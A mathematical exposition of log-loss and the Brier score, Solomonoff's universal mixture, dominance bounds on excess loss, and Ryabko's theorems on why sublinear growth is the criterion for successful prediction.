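Log-loss is infinite when a predictor gives probability zero to something that then happens, because a forecast of zero leads to the wrong decision at every threshold, and the logarithmic weights on thresholds near zero are so large that the total loss diverges. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is at most 2.

Many people have seen the infinite penalty for giving probability zero to something that then happens as a reason to avoid the logarithm. McCutcheon quotes Shuford, Albert and Massengill asking how one can give a student a score of minus infinity, and Selten calling such a mistake an "unforgivable sin" under the logarithmic rule. Selten also complained that the rule is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since there is seldom a good reason to say $10^{-5}$ rather than $10^{-10}$. Vovk reports that good machine learning algorithms often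 have infinite average log-loss on large test sets, which has helped to make the Brier score at least as popular as log-loss. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that very large penalties could make trainee forecasters afraid of confident predictions.

The usual fix is to set a floor on the stated probability. *RCProb* (2026) uses a floor of $10^{-15}$ and also reports the Brier score. A mistaken zero then adds 34.5 nats to the loss, but with a floor of $10^{-7}$ it would add only 16, so the result depends on an arbitrary constant. A floor also makes the score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, gives the example of a floor of 0.001. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.0005, its penalty is the same whether the forecaster states 0.0005 or zero, so the forecaster gets a better expected score by declaring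 the other outcome certain. The same calculation shows that claiming certainty gives a better expected score than stating the true probability whenever the rarer outcome has a probability below about 0.0027. The Brier score needs no floor, which is a good reason to use it for marking students or comparing algorithms on a finite test set.

Those who defend the infinite penalty point out that it is easy to avoid. McCutcheon notes that even an outcome given one chance in a trillion adds only about 40 bits of loss when it occurs. The reply to Selten's complaint is that a bad estimate of a rare outcome usually adds little loss on average. If a coin lands on its edge with probability $10^{-5}$ and the forecaster says $10^{-10}$, the expected excess is about 0.0001 nats per toss. The total excess still grows linearly, so the forecaster fails the criterion, but they would also fail with squared error.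 *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithm when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it gives forecasters a reason to think carefully before ruling anything out.

In sequence prediction, the infinite penalty is also justified because it occurs exactly when the predictor's conditional probabilities become undefined, so the predictor can make no further forecasts.

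A small adjustment to the predictor prevents infinite loss from a single forecast. At step $t$ of a binary sequence, the adjusted predictor moves the original forecast a fraction $1/(t+1)^2$ of the way towards 1/2, or forecasts 1/2 if the original predictor has no forecast. While the original predictor still has forecasts, the change adds at most $-\ln(1-1/(t+1)^2)$ to the loss at each step. These amounts sum to $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, over the whole infinite sequence. With the adjustment, the loss from any single forecast in the first million steps is at most about 28 nats.

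## Bounded excess loss and Solomonoff's predictor

Even when the loss from each forecast is limited, the total can grow linearly, but mixing predictors can keep the total excess loss below a fixed bound. In the earlier coin example, a forecaster who gave equal weight to a fair coin and a two-headed one never had an excess above $\ln 2$ on the two-headed coin. The same argument works for any list of candidate sources, even an infinite one, and Solomonoff's predictor applies it to a list that includes every computable source.

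### Mixtures and dominance

Take a finite or countably infinite class of candidate sources. Give each candidate $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, so that the weights add up to 1. The Bayesian mixture is

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n}).$$

The mixture's forecast for the next symbol is also a weighted average of the candidates' forecasts, but the weights change as symbols arrive. By Bayes' rule, candidate $\nu$ has weight $w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})/\xi(x_{<t})$ after the string $x_{<t}$. In the two-coin example, ten heads in a row raise the weight of the two-headed coin from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025.

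Now suppose that the true source $\mu$ is one of the candidates and has weight $w$. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping every term except the one for $\mu$ can't make the sum larger. That gives the first of three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\xi(x_{1:n}) &\ge w\,\mu(x_{1:n}),\\
\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} &\le \ln\frac1w,\\
D_n = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] &\le \ln\frac1w.
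\end{aligned}$$

The first line is dominance, which means the predictor gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the source gives it. The second line follows from the first by rearranging and taking logarithms, and the third by averaging over strings from the source.

The bound holds for every $n$ and doesn't depend on $n$, so the average excess $D_n/n$ is at most $\ln(1/w)/n$, which goes to zero. The proof assumes only that the source is on the list. The symbols don't have to be independent, and the source doesn't have to be stationary, so its statistics can change over time. It could change its rules every thousand steps, or print the digits of π. The second line also holds for each string separately, as Chedid points out, so the excess can't exceed $\ln(1/w)$ even on an unlucky run, although the sublinear criterion constrains only the expected excess.

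With $N$ equally weighted candidates the bound is $\ln N$, so extra candidates raise it only slowly. Not knowing which of a million sources is the true one adds at most 13.8 nats to the total loss, however long the sequence.

The argument needs $w$ to be positive, but an uncountable class can't give every member a positive weight. Laplace's rule, for example, is a mixture over coins of every bias from 0 to 1, with uniform weight and an integral in place of the sum. No single coin has positive weight, so the bound doesn't apply, and on the always-heads coin the excess grows like $\ln n$.

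Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows how much difference a positive weight makes. If half the weight goes to Laplace's rule and half to the coin that always lands heads, the excess loss on that coin now stays below $\ln 2$, and on any other coin it is at most $\ln 2$ more than under Laplace's rule alone. After 1,000 heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1/1,002, while the mixture gives it about one in a million. The mixture also gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 to the hypothesis that every future toss will land heads, which has probability zero under Laplace's rule however many heads have come up. Hutter's own example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which no number of black ravens can confirm under Laplace's rule.

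### Programs from coin tosses

Solomonoff's construction covers all computable hypotheses at once, so we don't have to add them by hand. It uses a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and prints symbols that it can't erase. If we choose each bit of the program by tossing a fair coin, the universal mixture $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string $x$.

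A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs count for more. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, writes the result as a sum,

$$M(x) = \sum_p 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum includes a program if its output begins with $x$ and wouldn't do so without the program's last bit. This second condition avoids counting the same coin tosses twice.

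Suppose, for example, that some 10-bit program prints ones forever. The coin tosses produce it with probability 1/1,024, so $M$ gives every string of ones, however long, a probability of at least 1/1,024. Its excess loss on that sequence is therefore at most $10\ln 2$, or about 6.9 nats. The excess loss of Laplace's rule reaches 6.9 nats after 1,000 symbols and keeps growing.

$M$ also covers random sources, although each program is deterministic once we fix its bits. A program can begin with a description of the source $\mu$ and use the coin tosses that follow to draw symbols with $\mu$'s probabilities. The output begins with $x$ if the first tosses give the description and the later ones draw $x$. If the description has $K(\mu)$ bits, the probability of both is $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. So $M$ dominates every computable source, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

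We can also write down the mixture directly, with weights of exactly $2^{-K(\nu)}$. These are legitimate weights because $K$ counts only descriptions that mark their own end, so no description is the start of another, and the code-length inequality that applied to codewords keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. Hutter reports that this mixture and $M$ agree up to a constant factor. For the explicit mixture, the three-line proof gives

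$$D_n \le K(\mu)\ln 2 \quad\text{for every } n.$$

For $M$ the bound has an additional constant, the same for every source, which most statements of the result leave out.

For a source with a 100-bit description, the total excess loss is therefore at most $100\ln 2$, or about 69 nats. Over a million symbols, that is less than 0.0001 nats per symbol.

If the source is deterministic, we can also bound the number of mistakes. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the symbol to which $M$ gives the higher probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains that whenever this forecaster is wrong, the symbol that occurs had a probability of at most 1/2, so $M$'s probability for the string so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at no more than 1 and, by dominance, never drops below $2^{-100}$, so it can halve at most 100 times. The forecaster therefore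 makes at most 100 errors on the whole infinite sequence.

Hutter shows that no forecaster can improve on this count for a general class of sources. Take $2^{100}$ sequences, one for each possible value of the first 100 bits, and give them equal weights. Whatever bit a forecaster names at each of the first 100 steps, all 100 predictions are wrong for one of these sequences.

The bound can still be very loose on a particular source. In one of Hutter's examples, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound permits up to a million errors, but after the first picture, the only thing left to learn is that it repeats. For such cases, Hutter gives a second bound on future forecasting errors. It depends on the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who has already seen the data, plus the complexity of the number of symbols seen.

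### Missing probability

Some programs print a few symbols and then halt, or compute for ever without printing anything more. If a program prints 0101 and nothing else, it contributes to $M(0101)$ but not to $M(01010)$ or $M(01011)$. As a result,

$$M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).$$

The forecast probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no next symbol appears. A function with this kind of shortfall is a semimeasure.

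The leak doesn't affect the bound. Dominance compares $M$ with the source one string at a time, so $M$'s probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The leak lowers $M$'s probabilities for real continuations and so raises its log-loss, but the bound of $K(\mu)\ln 2$ already includes that increase. Hutter notes that some of the results fail if the source leaks too, so the source has to be a proper distribution.

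Solomonoff preferred to repair the leak by rescaling the two forecasts at every step so they add up to 1. Rescaling multiplies each forecast by at least 1, so it can't lower the probability of any string or raise the loss on it. Solomonoff adds that rescaling can make the constant in the error bound much smaller.

Rescaling matters more on some sequences, such as those in which every second symbol repeats the one before it and the other symbols follow no computable rule. Leike cites a proof that the rescaled forecasts for the predictable symbols converge to 1 on such sequences. There is no such guarantee for $M$ without rescaling.

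Semimeasures also solve a technical problem with mixing over all computable distributions. The mixture needs a program that lists them, but no such program exists, because no program can check in general whether a candidate's probabilities add up correctly. The mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this problem by enlarging the class to include every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. A program can list this larger class, and, as Hutter explains, the mixture over the class also belongs to it.

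### Why no program can compute M

We can approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but we can't tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print $x$. Chedid traces this difficulty to the halting problem, since there is no general method for determining which computations will eventually produce output. Forecasts are even harder to approximate because a forecast is a ratio of two values of $M$. Our estimate of it can rise or fall as the computation continues, and at any stage it may be too high or too low.

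No computable predictor has bounded excess loss on every computable sequence. To defeat a given predictor, we continue the sequence at each step with the symbol to which the predictor gives less probability. If the predictor is computable, we can calculate each forecast to within 0.01 and pick a symbol with probability at most 0.51. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor loses at least 0.67 nats on every symbol, so its excess loss grows linearly. $M$ has bounded excess loss on every computable sequence, so it can't be computable.

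### Fast in total, slow step by step

Leike describes $M$'s convergence as both fast and slow. The fast part follows from the bound. On a deterministic sequence, the probability that $M$ withholds from the right symbol at any step is at most the log-loss at that step, because $1-q\le-\ln q$. For the sequence of ones with its 10-bit program, these withheld probabilities add up to at most 6.9 over the entire infinite sequence, so they must shrink to zero. (What bounded or sublinear excess implies for forecasts in general takes a longer argument.)

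But no computable schedule tells us how quickly they shrink. To see why, take any program $p$ that prints the right first $n-1$ symbols. We can turn it into a program that goes wrong at step $n$ by adding a description of $n$ and an instruction to run $p$ for $n-1$ symbols and then print the wrong one. The new program is longer by $K(n)$ bits plus a constant. Doing this to every such $p$ shows that

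$$M(\text{wrong symbol at step } n \mid x_{<n}) \;\ge\; c\,2^{-K(n)}$$

for some fixed $c>0$. For the sequence of ones, Hutter proves that this is also the right size, up to another constant factor.

For most $n$, describing $n$ takes at least about $\log_2 n$ bits, so $2^{-K(n)}$ is at most about $1/n$. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Given any computable schedule that falls steadily to zero, let $n_k$ be the first step at which it is below $2^{-k}$. We can compute $n_k$ from $k$, so describing it takes only about as many bits as describing $k$, which is less than $2\log_2 k$ plus a constant. At step $n_k$, the probability of the wrong symbol is therefore at least a constant times $1/k^2$, which is far above $2^{-k}$ once $k$ is large. So this probability exceeds the schedule infinitely often.

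Leike's formula applies the slow rate to the error at every step, which can't be right, because errors that shrank so slowly would have an infinite sum. The rate applies to the largest error still to come. On a sequence of ones, by contrast, Laplace's rule has a computable rate, but its errors add up to infinity, because after $n$ ones it assigns probability $1/(n+2)$ to the next symbol being a zero.

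Hutter points out that in Laplace's sunrise problem, $M$ gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 1,048,576, which is $2^{20}$, than on a typical day around then. He thinks this is "not completely absurd", since people expected software failures on 1 January 2000 and the number of cells in an early embryo follows powers of two. These spikes in probability also average out if we don't know on which day the sequence began. More importantly, the bound on total excess loss limits how large and how frequent they can be.

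The bound doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast will be accurate, because errors can come late. A short program can print zeros for $10^{100}$ steps and then print ones forever, and no predictor can tell from the zeros that the change is coming. Solomonoff considers a system that answers many algebra questions until its errors are small, and then gets its first question on linguistics. Its errors will rise again but stay within the bound, which was higher from the start because a source that answers questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that answers only algebra questions.

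### The choice of universal machine

Both $M$ and $K(\mu)$ depend on which universal machine we use. Any universal machine can run another's programs if we put a translator in front of them. If the translator is $c$ bits long, switching machines adds at most $c$ bits to any description and at most $c\ln 2$ nats to the bound.

$c$ can be arbitrarily large. We can build a new machine from an ordinary universal machine by putting a million zeros in front of each of its programs and making the new machine print one chosen sequence whenever a program starts with a 1. The new machine is still universal, but its version of $M$ gives the chosen sequence a probability of at least 1/2, and the bound for other sources rises by about 693,000 nats.

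The usual reply is that the constant doesn't grow with $n$. Leike notes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine. This is enough to defend the sublinear criterion, since any constant divided by $n$ goes to zero, but it is little help to a forecaster with finite data. After a million symbols, a constant of 693,000 nats comes to 0.69 nats per symbol, which is also what a forecaster who always assigns probability 1/2 would lose on a deterministic sequence. Leike accepts that the constant rules out any finite-time guarantee that is independent of the machine.

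Hutter concedes that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, and suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the sequence. The whole string is then long, so the choice among reasonable machines matters less. He also expects translators between natural machines to be reasonably short. That is plausible for the programming languages people use, but there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. If we define one as a machine with a short translator to some reference machine, we still have to explain why the reference machine is natural.

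Solomonoff saw the dependence on the machine as useful. A researcher who knows something about a problem can build that knowledge into the machine by giving helpful concepts short codes, which shortens the description of the source and lowers the bound. On this view, choosing a machine means choosing prior beliefs, which seems unavoidable. But then $M$ can't be the one prior that everybody should start from.

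### Pareto optimality

The bounds limit a mixture's excess loss but don't rule out a better predictor. A predictor is Pareto-optimal for a class of sources if no other predictor does at least as well on every source in the class and strictly better on at least one. Hutter proves that Bayesian mixtures are Pareto-optimal for excess log-loss, squared error and the expected loss from decisions, but not for sums of absolute differences.

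For excess log-loss, the proof is an average. Write $D_n(\nu,\rho)$ for the excess of predictor $\rho$ when the source is $\nu$, and compare a rival $\rho$ with the mixture $\xi$, using the mixture's own weights:

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl[D_n(\nu,\rho)-D_n(\nu,\xi)\bigr] = \sum_{x_{1:n}}\xi(x_{1:n})\ln\frac{\xi(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})} \;\ge\; 0.$$

The source's own probabilities cancel in the difference, leaving a relative entropy, which is zero only if $\rho$ and $\xi$ agree on all strings of length $n$. If the rival $\rho$ were at least as good as the mixture $\xi$ everywhere, no term on the left would be positive, so the sum would have to be zero and $\rho$ would equal $\xi$ on these strings.

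The last step requires $\xi$'s probabilities to add up to 1. $M$'s probabilities don't, and rescaling them so that they do lowers the log-loss on every source, so $M$ itself isn't Pareto-optimal in this sense.

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Every mixture with positive weights meets it, including one that gives the always-heads coin a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A forecaster who always says 1/2 also meets it for any class that contains a fair coin, because the forecaster has zero excess on that coin and any rival that matches this must make the same forecasts. So a predictor can be Pareto-optimal and still have linear excess on most of the class. For agents whose actions affect what they observe next, Leike proves that the requirement excludes no policy at all, since every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

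Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition, "a minimal demand", and allows that a large improvement on many sources might be worth a small loss on a few. The averaged inequality limits such trades. If a rival does worse than the mixture on only one source, its gain on any other is at most that loss multiplied by the weight of the source where it loses and divided by the weight of the source where it gains. If the first source has weight $2^{-10}$ and the second $2^{-20}$, an extra nat of loss on the second can save at most 1/1,024 of a nat on the first. In the other direction the limit is 1,024 nats, but the mixture's excess loss on the second source is at most 13.9 nats, so the inequality hardly restricts trades that favour complicated sources.

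Hutter argues separately for the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Suppose a short program can compute some other weights $v_\nu$. That program also gives a way to describe sources, in which $\nu$ takes about $\log_2(1/v_\nu)$ bits. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description, so it exceeds this by at most a constant. The universal weights therefore give a bound that is at most a constant worse on every source and may be much better on some.

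Hutter calls this apparent derivation of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, "more of a bootstrap argument". It assumes a preference for simplicity by admitting only sources that a program can approximate and only weights that a short program can compute. He also points out that the weights aren't unique. The universal mixture is itself on Levin's list, so any mixture that gives every candidate on the list a positive weight includes the universal mixture and dominates everything it dominates. All such mixtures agree up to a constant factor, though the factor may be enormous.

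## Why sublinear growth is the dividing line

The universal mixture $M$ has bounded excess log-loss on every computable source, which is stronger than the sublinear growth the criterion requires. There are four arguments for requiring only sublinear growth. First, linear growth is trivial to achieve. Second, for some very simple classes of sources, no predictor keeps its excess log-loss bounded on every source in the class. Third, averaging a successful predictor with others produces another successful predictor. Fourth, if any predictor succeeds on a class of sources, some mixture of sources from that class also succeeds.

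### Linear growth comes free

A predictor that gives each of $m$ symbols the probability $1/m$ loses $\ln m$ on every symbol. The source's own expected loss is never negative, so the predictor's expected excess loss over $n$ symbols is at most $n\ln m$ for any source. This bound is 0.69 nats per symbol for a binary sequence and 1.39 for the four letters of DNA. The predictor never learns, so linear growth alone is not evidence of learning.

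The argument rules out only a slope of $\ln m$. A slope of 0.01 might be very hard to reach, and for some classes of sources no predictor can reduce the slope to zero. A better reason for singling out zero is that $D_n/n$ is the average relative entropy between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. If it stays above some positive number, the forecasts remain wrong by at least a fixed amount on average, however much data comes in.

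### Bounded growth and the unknown coin

If we required the excess to stay bounded, no predictor would succeed on every coin. Krichevsky proved that the best growth rate for a coin of unknown bias is about $\tfrac12\ln n$. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Daniil Ryabko, 2016) gives the best achievable loss as $\tfrac12\log n + 1$.

A counting argument shows where the half comes from. Take 50 coins with biases 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. In 10,000 tosses, each coin has at least a 95% chance of landing heads with a frequency within 0.01 of its bias. These 50 ranges of frequencies don't overlap, so the probabilities that a predictor gives them add up to at most 1, and at least half of the ranges get no more than 1/25 each. Take one of those coins and lump all strings of tosses into two outcomes, inside the coin's range or outside it. Lumping never raises relative entropy,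 so

$$D_n \ge 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.04} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.96} \approx 2.9 \text{ nats}.$$

With a million tosses, the ranges can be ten times narrower, so there are 500 coins and the same calculation gives 5.0 nats. In general, $n$ tosses are enough to distinguish about $\sqrt n$ coins. A predictor that has to allow for all of them can give each only about $1/\sqrt n$ of its probability, and the negative logarithm of that share is $\tfrac12\ln n$.

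A predictor can have bounded excess on some coins. $M$ does on the coin with bias 2/3, because that coin has a short description. But any one predictor can have bounded excess for only countably many biases. The proof uses the sets $T_p$, where $T_p$ contains the infinite sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to $p$. Daniil Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, uses the same sets to show that no predictor can match every coin's probabilities for all future events. The sets don't overlap, so a predictor can give probability above 1/2 to at most one of them, above 1/3 to at most two, and so on, which means at most countably many have positive probability. Every other $T_p$ has probability 0 under the predictor but probability 1 under the coin with bias $p$. So for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a test on finitely many tosses that has probability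 above $1-\varepsilon$ of being passed under the coin and below $\varepsilon$ under the predictor. Grouping strings by whether they pass shows that the excess eventually gets close to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ or higher, so it has no bound.

This applies to $M$ too. If we required bounded excess, $M$ would fail on nearly every coin.

### Why not stop at the logarithm?

The coin example shows that the threshold must be above bounded growth, but it is compatible with a threshold stricter than sublinear growth, such as a constant times $\ln n$. That stricter threshold would exclude another of Ryabko's examples, the set of all binary sequences in which the number of zeros among the first $n$ symbols is always less than $\sqrt n$. Zeros become ever rarer in these sequences, but they can appear at any time.

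Suppose the predictor assigns probability $1/(t+1)$ to a zero at step $t$. The ones then add at most $\ln(n+1)$ to the total loss. There are fewer than $\sqrt n$ zeros, and each adds at most $\ln(n+1)$, so the excess loss is below $(\sqrt n+1)\ln(n+1)$. After a million symbols, this bound is about 13,800 nats, or 0.014 per symbol, and the average excess goes to zero as $n$ grows.

No predictor can do this with logarithmic excess. There are more than $e^{4600}$ ways to place 706 zeros among the second half-million symbols, and all of them satisfy the rule if the first half-million symbols are ones. The predictor's probabilities for these strings sum to at most 1, so its loss exceeds 4,600 nats on at least one of them. Repeating the construction in ever longer blocks gives a single sequence on which the excess exceeds every multiple of $\ln n$ infinitely often. A logarithmic threshold would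 therefore rule out all predictors for this class, including one whose forecasts are almost always excellent.

### Dominance with shrinking coefficients

The examples so far have a common form. A predictor dominates a source with coefficients $c_n$ if

$$\rho(x_{1:n}) \ge c_n\,\mu(x_{1:n})$$

for every string. Ordinary dominance is the case in which $c_n$ is a constant. Dividing, taking logarithms and averaging, as in the proof for mixtures, gives

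$$D_n \le \ln\frac{1}{c_n}.$$

So the predictor succeeds if $\tfrac1n\ln(1/c_n)$ tends to zero, that is, if the coefficients shrink more slowly than any exponential. Ryabko and Hutter state the result in this form and note that exponentially decreasing coefficients aren't enough. Even the predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each bit dominates every binary source with coefficients $2^{-n}$.

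| Predictor and source | Coefficient $c_n$ | Bound on $D_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture that includes the source with weight $w$ | $w$ | $\ln(1/w)$ |
| Laplace's rule, any coin | $1/(n+1)$ | $\ln(n+1)$ |
| Laplace's rule, independent draws of four letters | $6/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3))$ or smaller | about $3\ln n$ |
| A separate Laplace's rule after each pattern of $k$ bits, any source with memory $k$ | $2^{-k}(n+1)^{-2^k}$ | $2^k\ln(n+1)+k\ln 2$ |
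| Always 1/2, any binary source | $2^{-n}$ | $n\ln 2$ |

Dominance with coefficients is sufficient for success but not necessary, because it has to hold even for strings that the source almost never produces. Leike makes this point about a closely related condition. For example, suppose a source produces a one with probability 0.9 at each step until the first zero, and fair coin tosses after that. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 has an expected excess loss of 0.37 nats per step up to and including the first zero. The first zero comes at step ten on average, so the expected total excess never exceeds 3.7 nats. Yet the source assigns a string of $n$ ones $1.8^n$ times the probability that the predictor does, so the coefficients have to shrink exponentially for dominance to hold.

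### Averaging predictors

Suppose $\rho$ succeeds on a source and $\chi$ is any other predictor, good or bad. Average the probabilities they give to whole strings:

$$\rho' = \tfrac12(\rho+\chi).$$

Since $\chi$'s probabilities can't be negative, $\rho'(x_{1:n})\ge\tfrac12\rho(x_{1:n})$ for every string, and therefore

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\rho'(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})}\right] + \ln 2.$$

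Averaging $\rho$ and $\chi$ adds at most 0.69 nats to the excess loss of either one over the entire sequence. So if one predictor succeeds on one class of sources and the other on a second class, their average succeeds on both. If a predictor has weight $w$ instead of 1/2, averaging adds at most $\ln(1/w)$ to its excess. Ryabko remarks in the 2020 monograph that this simple bound takes some getting used to, because it depends only on the initial weight, not on the source or on how the weights change as the data come in.

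Other standards of success are more fragile. Ryabko and Hutter give an example in which the source always produces ones. The first predictor, $\rho$, gives a one the probability $n/(n+1)$ at step $n$, which converges to the true probability of 1. The second predictor, $\chi$, gives a one the probability 1 except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the previous number, where it gives a one the probability $1/\sqrt n$.

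Between its blunders, $\chi$ predicts perfectly, which is slightly better than $\rho$, so $\chi$ gains weight in the average. Just before step 256, it has 97% of the weight. The average then gives a one a probability of only 9%, although $\rho$ alone would have given it 99.6%. At step 65,536, the average gives a one a probability of 0.6%. These bad forecasts keep recurring and get worse each time, so averaging has destroyed step-by-step convergence. However, the total excess is still only 10.7 nats after step 65,536. Each blunder adds a large loss, but blunders are so rare that the excess per symbol goes to zero.

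Averaging can also ruin a predictor whose average error is small, if we measure error by the absolute difference between true and stated probabilities. For example, a predictor for a fair coin might always give heads a probability of 1/2, except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives heads probability zero. These steps are so rare that its average absolute error goes to zero. Suppose we average it with a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/3. Sooner or later, heads comes up at an exceptional step. The first predictor has then given the whole string probability zero, so it has no weight left, and the average gives heads a probability of 1/3 from then on. The first predictor fails the log-loss criterion because its excess log-loss is infinite.

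These examples support measuring success by cumulative log-loss, but they don't show where to set the threshold, because a predictor with bounded or logarithmic excess loss also keeps that property when we average it with another. They also don't show that step-by-step accuracy is unimportant. The cumulative criterion lets us combine predictors without checking how they interact, while someone who needs step-by-step accuracy has to choose more carefully which predictors to combine.

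### What M can predict outside its list

That freedom lets $M$ succeed on some sources outside its own mixture. One example is a coin whose bias no program can compute, such as a bias whose binary digits come from an endless series of other coin tosses. Almost every possible bias is uncomputable, because only countably many numbers are computable. $M$ mixes only sources that a program can at least approximate, so its mixture doesn't include this coin.

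But Laplace's rule is a short program, and it works for every coin. Since it is a computable distribution over sequences, it is on $M$'s list, with a weight of about $2^{-K(L)}$, where $K(L)$ is the length of its shortest description. $M$ therefore inherits its bound:

$$D_n \le \ln(n+1) + K(L)\ln 2 + c,$$

where the constant $c$ doesn't depend on the coin. If describing Laplace's rule took 200 bits, and we ignore $c$, the excess after a million tosses would be at most 152 nats, or 0.00015 per toss. Krichevsky's variant of the rule is also computable, so $M$'s excess in fact grows no faster than $\tfrac12\ln n$ plus a constant. The earlier argument about the sets $T_p$ shows that it can't stay bounded except on countably many coins.

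The same reasoning covers the much larger class of stationary sources, for which the probability of seeing a given string is the same at every position in the sequence. Each symbol may depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. In 1988, Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor for all stationary sources by mixing predictors for sources with memory 1, 2, 3 and so on.

To see why it works, let $h_k$ be the entropy of the next symbol when we know the previous $k$ symbols. Knowing more can only help, so $h_k$ falls as $k$ grows, towards a limit $h$. The source's own loss is at least $h$ per symbol on average. The predictor for memory $k$ does almost as well as the best rule that looks only at the last $k$ symbols, so its loss is at most $h_k$ per symbol plus a term that vanishes. If it has weight $w_k$ in the mixture, the mixture's excess satisfies

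$$\frac{D_n}{n} \le h_k - h + \frac{\ln(1/w_k)}{n} + \text{a term that goes to zero}.$$

In the long run, the average excess is therefore at most $h_k-h$ for every $k$. Since $h_k-h$ gets arbitrarily close to zero, the average excess goes to zero.

This mixture is computable, so $M$ includes it and succeeds on every stationary source, computable or not. Boris Ryabko also proved that no predictor's forecasts converge at every step for every stationary source. A predictor can therefore meet the sublinear criterion on this whole class, but not a criterion that requires good forecasts at every step.

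### If any predictor works, a mixture works

So far, each class has needed its own construction. Daniil Ryabko proved a general result that holds for any class of sources, even an uncountable one with no parameters or structure. If some predictor has sublinear excess on every source in the class, then so does a mixture of countably many sources from that class, with suitable weights.

Coins show how a countable mixture can cover an uncountable class. Mix only the coins with rational biases. If the true bias is $p$ and $q$ is a rational number with weight $w_q$, then

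$$D_n \le \ln\frac{1}{w_q} + n\left[p\ln\frac pq + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

Let $p$ be $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.7071. With $q=5/7$, the bracket is about 0.00012, which adds up to 124 nats over a million tosses. With $q=70/99$, the total is only 0.003 nats. The second fraction will probably have a smaller weight, but that adds only a fixed amount to the loss, so the second fraction still gives a lower total on a long enough sequence. Since there is always a closer fraction, the average excess goes to zero.

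The general proof uses a predictor $\rho$ that is known to succeed to choose the members of the mixture. Ryabko outlines the same idea in *Characterizing predictable classes of processes*. For a fixed length $n$ and each source $\mu$ in the class, let $T_\mu$ be the set of strings $x$ of length $n$ for which $\mu(x) \ge \rho(x)/n$. A string drawn from $\mu$ falls in this set with probability at least $1-1/n$.

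We now choose sources one at a time, each time taking the source whose set adds the most probability under $\rho$ to what the earlier sets cover. The added pieces don't overlap, and none is larger than the one before, so the $k$-th piece has probability at most $1/k$ under $\rho$. After $j$ choices, the part of any $T_\mu$ that is still uncovered has probability at most about $1/j$ under $\rho$.

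The proof uses sublinear excess at this step. If $\mu$ often produced strings to which $\rho$ gave a total probability of only $1/j$, then $\rho$ would lose about $\ln j$ on them. Because $\rho$'s excess on $\mu$ is sublinear, we can choose $j$ so that $\ln j$ grows faster than this excess but more slowly than $n$. The probability under $\mu$ of an uncovered string then goes to zero.

The $k$-th chosen source gets a weight proportional to $1/k^2$. On every covered string, this mixture's probability is at least a constant times $\rho(x_{1:n})/(nj^2)$, so its loss exceeds that of $\rho$ by at most about $\ln n+2\ln j$, which is sublinear. The proof builds such a mixture for every $n$ and combines them with weights proportional to $1/n^2$, which adds about $2\ln n$ to the loss. To keep the loss on uncovered strings at most linear, the proof also mixes in, for each possible string of each length,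 a source that gives the string at least half the highest probability that any source in the class gives it. The total number of sources is still countable. The uncovered strings have vanishing probability, so they add only a sublinear amount to the expected excess loss.

The theorem shows where to look for a predictor, but its proof doesn't give a way to find one, since it assumes we already have $\rho$. The proof also leaves open the choice of weights, which can determine whether the mixture succeeds on a source outside it. In one of Ryabko's examples, source $k$ prints $k$ zeros and then ones forever, and the true source prints only zeros. The true source isn't in the mixture, but the mixture can still predict it by relying on sources that haven't switched to ones yet. With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the excess after 1,000 symbols is 7.4 nats and grows like $\ln n$. With weights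 of $2^{-k}$, it is 692 nats and grows linearly, so the mixture fails. If the true source is in the mixture, changing its weight changes the excess by at most a constant.

### Classes on which no predictor succeeds

The theorem assumes that some predictor succeeds on the whole class. When none does, the best achievable average is the smallest value of $D_n/n$ that a predictor can guarantee in the long run on every source in the class. Ryabko proved in 2016 that a mixture of countably many sources from the class achieves this value. For any predictor, there is also such a mixture whose long-run average excess is at least as low on every source in the class.

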